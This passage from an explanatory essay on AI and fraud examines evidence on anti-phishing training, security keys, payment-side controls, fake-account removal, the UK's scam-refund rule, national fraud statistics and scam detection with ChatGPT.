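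Over half the visits to the training pages lasted less than ten seconds, and fewer than 24% of users formally completed the material. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish lessons may be more careful anyway. Staff who had recently taken the compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long ago.

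Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found no significant benefit from training among 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. About half watched lectures and took a quiz, and nearly all the rest also did interactive exercises. Each person then received one fake phishing email. Click rates rose from 7% for easy emails to 15% for hard ones, regardless of training.

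The result is less precise than it looks because the untrained control group had only 462 people. With about 10% of people clicking, the comparison has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points. The study therefore can't rule out a two-point benefit like the one at UC San Diego Health, but it makes a large benefit unlikely.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), an earlier study of more than 14,000 employees over 15 months, found that lessons given after employees clicked on a phishing email could even make them more susceptible. Warnings on suspicious emails worked well, and so did asking staff to report them. Employees kept reporting throughout the study, and their reports identified new campaigns quickly without creating too much work.

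Reporting can succeed even when most people are fooled. If an email goes to 100 employees and each has a 5% chance of reporting it promptly, the chance that at least one does so is over 99%. The security team can then delete the other copies. Rozema and Davis found that in 36% to 55% of the combinations of email and training group they examined, somebody reported the email before anyone clicked. AI makes the clean-up harder if it writes a different email to each person, as in the Braunschweig trial, but the team can still search for a shared sender or link.

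Teaching people to look for signs of AI writing is unlikely to work for long. After people online began to treat long dashes as a sign of AI, a scam network later caught by OpenAI removed them from ChatGPT's text, either by hand or by asking the model to do so.

### Why a security key defeats a perfect fake page

A security key is a small device that proves to a website that its owner is logging in. A passkey does the same job with a secret stored on a phone or computer. Both work as follows:

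1. When a customer registers the key with a bank, the key creates a pair of linked numbers for the bank's web address. The private number stays secret, and the bank stores the public one.
2. At each login, the bank sends a new random number.
3. The browser passes this number to the key, together with the address of the page the customer is actually on.
4. If the key has a private number for that address, it uses it to sign the random number. The bank checks the signature with the public number.

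On a fake page, the browser reports the fake address, and the key produces no signature because it has no private number for that address. The fraudster can copy the bank's design and pass on the bank's random number, but can't change the address that the browser reports. The customer therefore can't give the login away, even if they believe the page is real.

A code sent by text message lacks this protection. The customer types it into the fake page, and the fraudster enters it on the real one a few seconds later.

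In 2019 Doerfler and colleagues, several of them at Google, published *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, a study of more than 350,000 attempts to hijack Google accounts. Google's summary of the research gave these shares of attacks blocked:

| Extra login check | Automated attacks | Mass phishing | Targeted attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
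| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

People who chose to use security keys in 2019 were probably more careful than average, but the key's design explains why it also stopped the targeted attacks. Google's checks burdened honest users too. In a sample of 1.2 million, 52% failed to sign in when challenged, though 97% got into their accounts within a short time.

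In the summer of 2022, criminals sent text messages with links to fake login pages to staff at Twilio and Cloudflare, two American technology companies. They got into Twilio's systems. At Cloudflare, three employees typed in their passwords, but the company required security keys, so the criminals could not log in with the passwords alone.

UK Finance, the British banking industry's trade body, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that criminals now routinely talk victims into revealing one-time codes, which they use to buy goods or add the victim's card to a digital wallet. Fraud using stolen card details for remote purchases, such as online shopping, reached a record 3.2 million cases in 2025. The average loss per case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, which UK Finance credits to the codes and related checks.

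If a bank lets customers who lose their key recover the account with a text message, a fraudster can attack the recovery process instead. A key also doesn't protect a customer who logs in to the real bank and sends the money to the fraudster.

### The banks that receive the money

Spammers can use AI to write any number of messages, but they still need a bank account that stays open, which AI can't supply. In 2011 Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues published *Click Trajectories*, which followed spam from the email to the payment. They analysed nearly a billion links over three months and bought some of the advertised medicines, software and fake luxury goods. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

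A spammer could replace a blocked domain in minutes for a few dollars, but finding another bank willing to process the card payments took much longer. In a 2012 follow-up study, McCoy and colleagues found that complaints from brand owners to the card networks closed merchant accounts and seriously disrupted some sellers, without anyone having to judge individual emails.

More recent British data show a similar concentration in bank transfers. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the UK's payments regulator, examined authorised push payment fraud, in which a scammer tricks the victim into making the transfer. In 2023, the worst payment firms received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their total transfers, as the best. Pressure on a few firms could therefore prevent a lot of fraud.

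But AI may also make it easier for criminals to open accounts. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, two companies that sell fraud detection describe criminals using deepfakes (AI-made images or video of a person) to pass identity checks.

### Removing fake accounts

Social media companies can likewise find fake accounts from how people create and run them, without reading the posts. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues spent ten months buying Twitter accounts from 27 sellers. They learned to recognise each seller's accounts from patterns in the names and sign-up process, and Twitter suspended about 95% of the accounts they linked to these sellers.

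The effect was large but brief. Immediately afterwards, 90% of the accounts the researchers bought did not work when they arrived. Two weeks later, the share was only 54%. The sellers had started to adapt, so a platform has to repeat this kind of operation with new patterns.

The number of fake accounts a company removes is a poor measure of how many remain. Meta removed about a billion fake Facebook accounts in the first quarter of 2025, mostly soon after they appeared, but estimated that 3% of monthly users were still fake. Facebook has over three billion monthly users, so that estimate implies more than 90 million fake accounts. A spammer who retries a blocked sign-up a thousand times adds a thousand to the count of removals without reaching a reader. For propaganda, a better measure is how many real people an operation reached before and after the company removed its accounts.

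### Making banks refund victims

Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most consumers who fall victim to authorised push payment fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Before then, many large banks refunded victims under a voluntary code, but the firm that received the money generally had much less reason to prevent the fraud. According to Seers, writing for Reuters in June 2026, no other country requires such refunds.

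The two main measures of what happened next give opposite results. UK Finance reported that losses to this kind of fraud rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, but Frontier Economics found that they were about 21% lower in the first year of the rule than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year.

The UK Finance and Frontier figures differ mainly because UK Finance counts a fraud when a firm closes the claim, while Frontier counts it on the day the victim paid. Victims of investment fraud may take 18 months on average to report it, which means many claims from 2025 concern payments made before the rule. UK Finance also includes payments that the rule doesn't cover.

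Frontier compared only frauds that victims reported within six months, which makes the two periods comparable but leaves out much investment fraud. Its 21% figure therefore applies mostly to frauds that people discover quickly. In the first half of 2026, authorised fraud rose by another 22% from a year earlier, to £316 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). If old investment frauds explain the increase, it should shrink from about the second half of 2026, as more claims involve payments made under the new rule.

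#### Did the rule cause the fall?

The rule applied to the whole market at once, so Frontier had no unaffected firms for comparison and instead looked at which firms improved most. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total transfers cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some didn't cut theirs at all.

One would expect this if the prospect of paying refunds made the worst firms act. Firms that have an unusually bad year tend to improve the next year anyway, but a fall of at least half at all five is large for chance alone. Firms also told Frontier that the rule had made them introduce or speed up controls such as payment holds and checks on incoming money.

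Some fraud may have moved to payments outside the rule. Losses through international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million. The consumer group Which? (2026) also pointed to a sharp rise in scams that use transfers within the same bank, which the rule doesn't cover either.

Frontier estimates that firms spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, so the £73 million reduction leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. This result depends heavily on displacement. If the whole £39 million rise in international losses were displaced fraud, the benefit would become a net cost of £10 million to £22 million. That assumption is extreme, and Frontier believes fraud would have grown without the rule, partly because of AI.

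Victims did get more of their money back, with firms refunding 65% of all such losses, up from 54%. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports a higher rate, 88%, because it counts only losses that fall under the rule. Frontier found no evidence for the objection that refunds may make people less careful, though only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule.

#### Duties in Australia and Singapore

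Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, covers more of the companies involved. It provides for banks, telephone companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. Companies that fail to do so can be fined around A$50 million and face claims from victims. Unlike in Britain, victims have no automatic right to a refund, and they may have to show which company failed.

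The Australian approach covers the places where scams begin. In Britain, UK Finance says that 66% of authorised push payment cases start online and another 17% through phone calls or texts, yet only payment firms have to refund the victims. Banks have an obvious interest in pointing this out, but they see only the payment, while a platform may have carried the fake advertisement for weeks.

Australian scam losses fell from A$2.74 billion in 2023 to A$2.03 billion in 2024. A national anti-scam centre, which opened in July 2023 to share information between companies and the police, is a more likely cause than the new law. The law came after the fall, so it could have contributed only by prompting companies to prepare for it.

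Since December 2024, Singapore has made banks and telephone companies pay for certain phishing losses if they neglect specified duties, such as alerting customers to transactions. The scheme does not cover victims who authorised the payment themselves.

### What national fraud totals can show

If fluent AI text were the main cause of fraud, losses should have risen in most countries after ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. The table compares official or industry totals for fraud losses in 2022 and 2024.

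| Country and source | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, internet crime reported to the FBI | $10.3 billion | $16.6 billion | +61% |
| United Kingdom, payment fraud reported by UK Finance | £1.21 billion | £1.23 billion | +1% |
| Australia, scams recorded by the National Anti-Scam Centre | A$3.1 billion | A$2.03 billion | −35% |
| Singapore, scams reported to the police | S$0.66 billion | S$1.11 billion | +68% |

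Fraudsters could use much the same AI models against all four countries, but losses moved in different directions. AI may still have increased fraud in all four, with Australia's defences more than offsetting the increase there. The totals don't distinguish AI's effect from the effects of changes in defences, cryptocurrency prices or how people report fraud. A few large cases can also distort them. One theft of about S$125 million made up more than a tenth of Singapore's losses in 2024.

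American losses were already growing quickly before ChatGPT. They rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, and have since grown by 21% to 33% a year. In 2025 they reached $20.9 billion, up 26%, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. People aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion, about 60% more than the year before, and that rise accounts for roughly two thirds of the national increase. AI might have helped criminals reach them, but so might anything else that makes people with savings easier to target.

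British payment fraud rose by 4% in 2025 and by 8% in the first half of 2026. Losses in Singapore fell by about 13% in the first half of 2025, to S$456 million.

#### Counting AI directly

The FBI has begun to count complaints that mention AI. It received over 22,000 in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. These complaints accounted for about 4% of all reported losses and about 7% of investment fraud losses ($632 million out of $8.6 billion).

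The FBI says these figures may be too low, and for translation and drafting they almost certainly are. Victims may recognise a cloned voice or a faked video of a celebrity once the fraud comes to light, but those who received a well-translated payment message have no reason to mention AI, because the message looked like ordinary writing. The count is also a poor measure of how much AI helps fraudsters, since some of the frauds would have succeeded without it.

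#### People who never report

Many victims tell nobody because they feel ashamed, expect no help or don't yet know they have lost anything. According to Frontier, only about half of British victims of authorised push payment fraud ask for their money back.

A change in reporting can look like a change in fraud. If the share of victims who come forward rises from 50% to 60%, reported losses rise by 20% even if criminals steal the same amount. A refund scheme gives victims a new reason to come forward, so it could make fraud appear to rise while reducing it. Frontier found no sign that this had happened in Britain.

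Different databases can also show opposite trends for the same period. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Britain's National Fraud Database received over 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026, a record for those months. Yet UK Finance's count of unauthorised frauds, in which someone other than the account holder makes the payment, fell by 17%. UK Finance counts only cases with a loss, so if banks stop more attempts, its count can fall while the National Fraud Database's rises.

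### Using ChatGPT to spot scams

The language abilities that help fraudsters also help recipients recognise scams. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT up to three times as often to identify scams as to run them. It also reported that ChatGPT had helped people recognise every scam operation the company had disrupted since its previous threat report.

OpenAI's report didn't explain how it made the estimate, and three is the upper limit because the estimate says "up to". Counting uses also understates what a fraudster gets from each one, since a single translation is enough to write to 20,000 people. If three recipients ask ChatGPT about the message, the other 19,997 still have to judge it for themselves. Those who ask are already suspicious, so some would have refused to pay anyway.

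A model can judge a suspected scam message better for the recipient than for the fraudster, because the recipient can add the sender's address, the link and the fact that they have no account with the bank named in the message. A provider that blocked translations of payment messages would take this help away from anyone who gets one in a foreign language.

### Victims who pay willingly

Banks have become better at stopping payments that go to someone other than the person the victim meant to pay. The payment message in the running example works this way, as do fake invoices and calls from someone posing as a police officer. British losses to such frauds were about £139 million in 2025, just under a quarter of all authorised push payment losses, down from over half in 2020.

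This happened while AI writing and translation became almost free. One likely reason is that British banks now check whether the name a customer enters matches the name on the receiving account. A fraudster who imitates the bank's style perfectly can still fail because the account is in a different name. Criminals may also have switched to frauds that banks find harder to stop.

Those other frauds cost victims £437 million in 2025, up 35% in a year. The goods, the investment or the romance is fake, but the money reaches the person the victim intended to pay, so the name check does not flag the payment. UK Finance says that people who believe in an investment tend to continue despite warnings, and that the first payments are often too small to look unusual. These frauds rely on long conversations, which AI can now help write.

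A person can sometimes intervene where an automatic warning fails. Under a British scheme called the Banking Protocol, branch staff who suspect that a customer is being defrauded can call the police. The scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and prevented losses of £58.8 million, or about £4,900 per call. However, it mainly protects people who visit a branch.

Singapore has gone further and, since July 2025, has let police order banks to block a person's transfers for up to 30 days at a time if that person insists on paying a suspected scammer. The order gives relatives and officers time to persuade the victim, but it also overrides the decision of an adult about their own money, who may lose a real investment if the police are wrong.

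### Broadcasters and dossiers

State broadcasters don't need fake accounts, so removing such accounts does little to limit their reach. The Russian state media staff who used Claude as a sub-editor already had a television audience. A government can ban a broadcaster, as the European Union did with Russia's RT and Sputnik in March 2022, and the ban applies whoever or whatever wrote the scripts. But it also stops accurate reports, and other governments can use the same power against critics. Governments are also unlikely to ban broadcasters that support them, such as the Central African radio station whose staff contracts require loyalty to the president.

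Covert surveillance leaves the target with even less to act on. Some of the Chinese-language users whom OpenAI banned in 2025 had asked ChatGPT to draft proposals for large systems to monitor social media conversations. A platform can limit how many posts an account may read and remove fake accounts that enter private groups, but neither measure helps once someone has copied the posts. An exile named in a surveillance dossier receives no message to report, and may learn of it only when officers visit their family back home.
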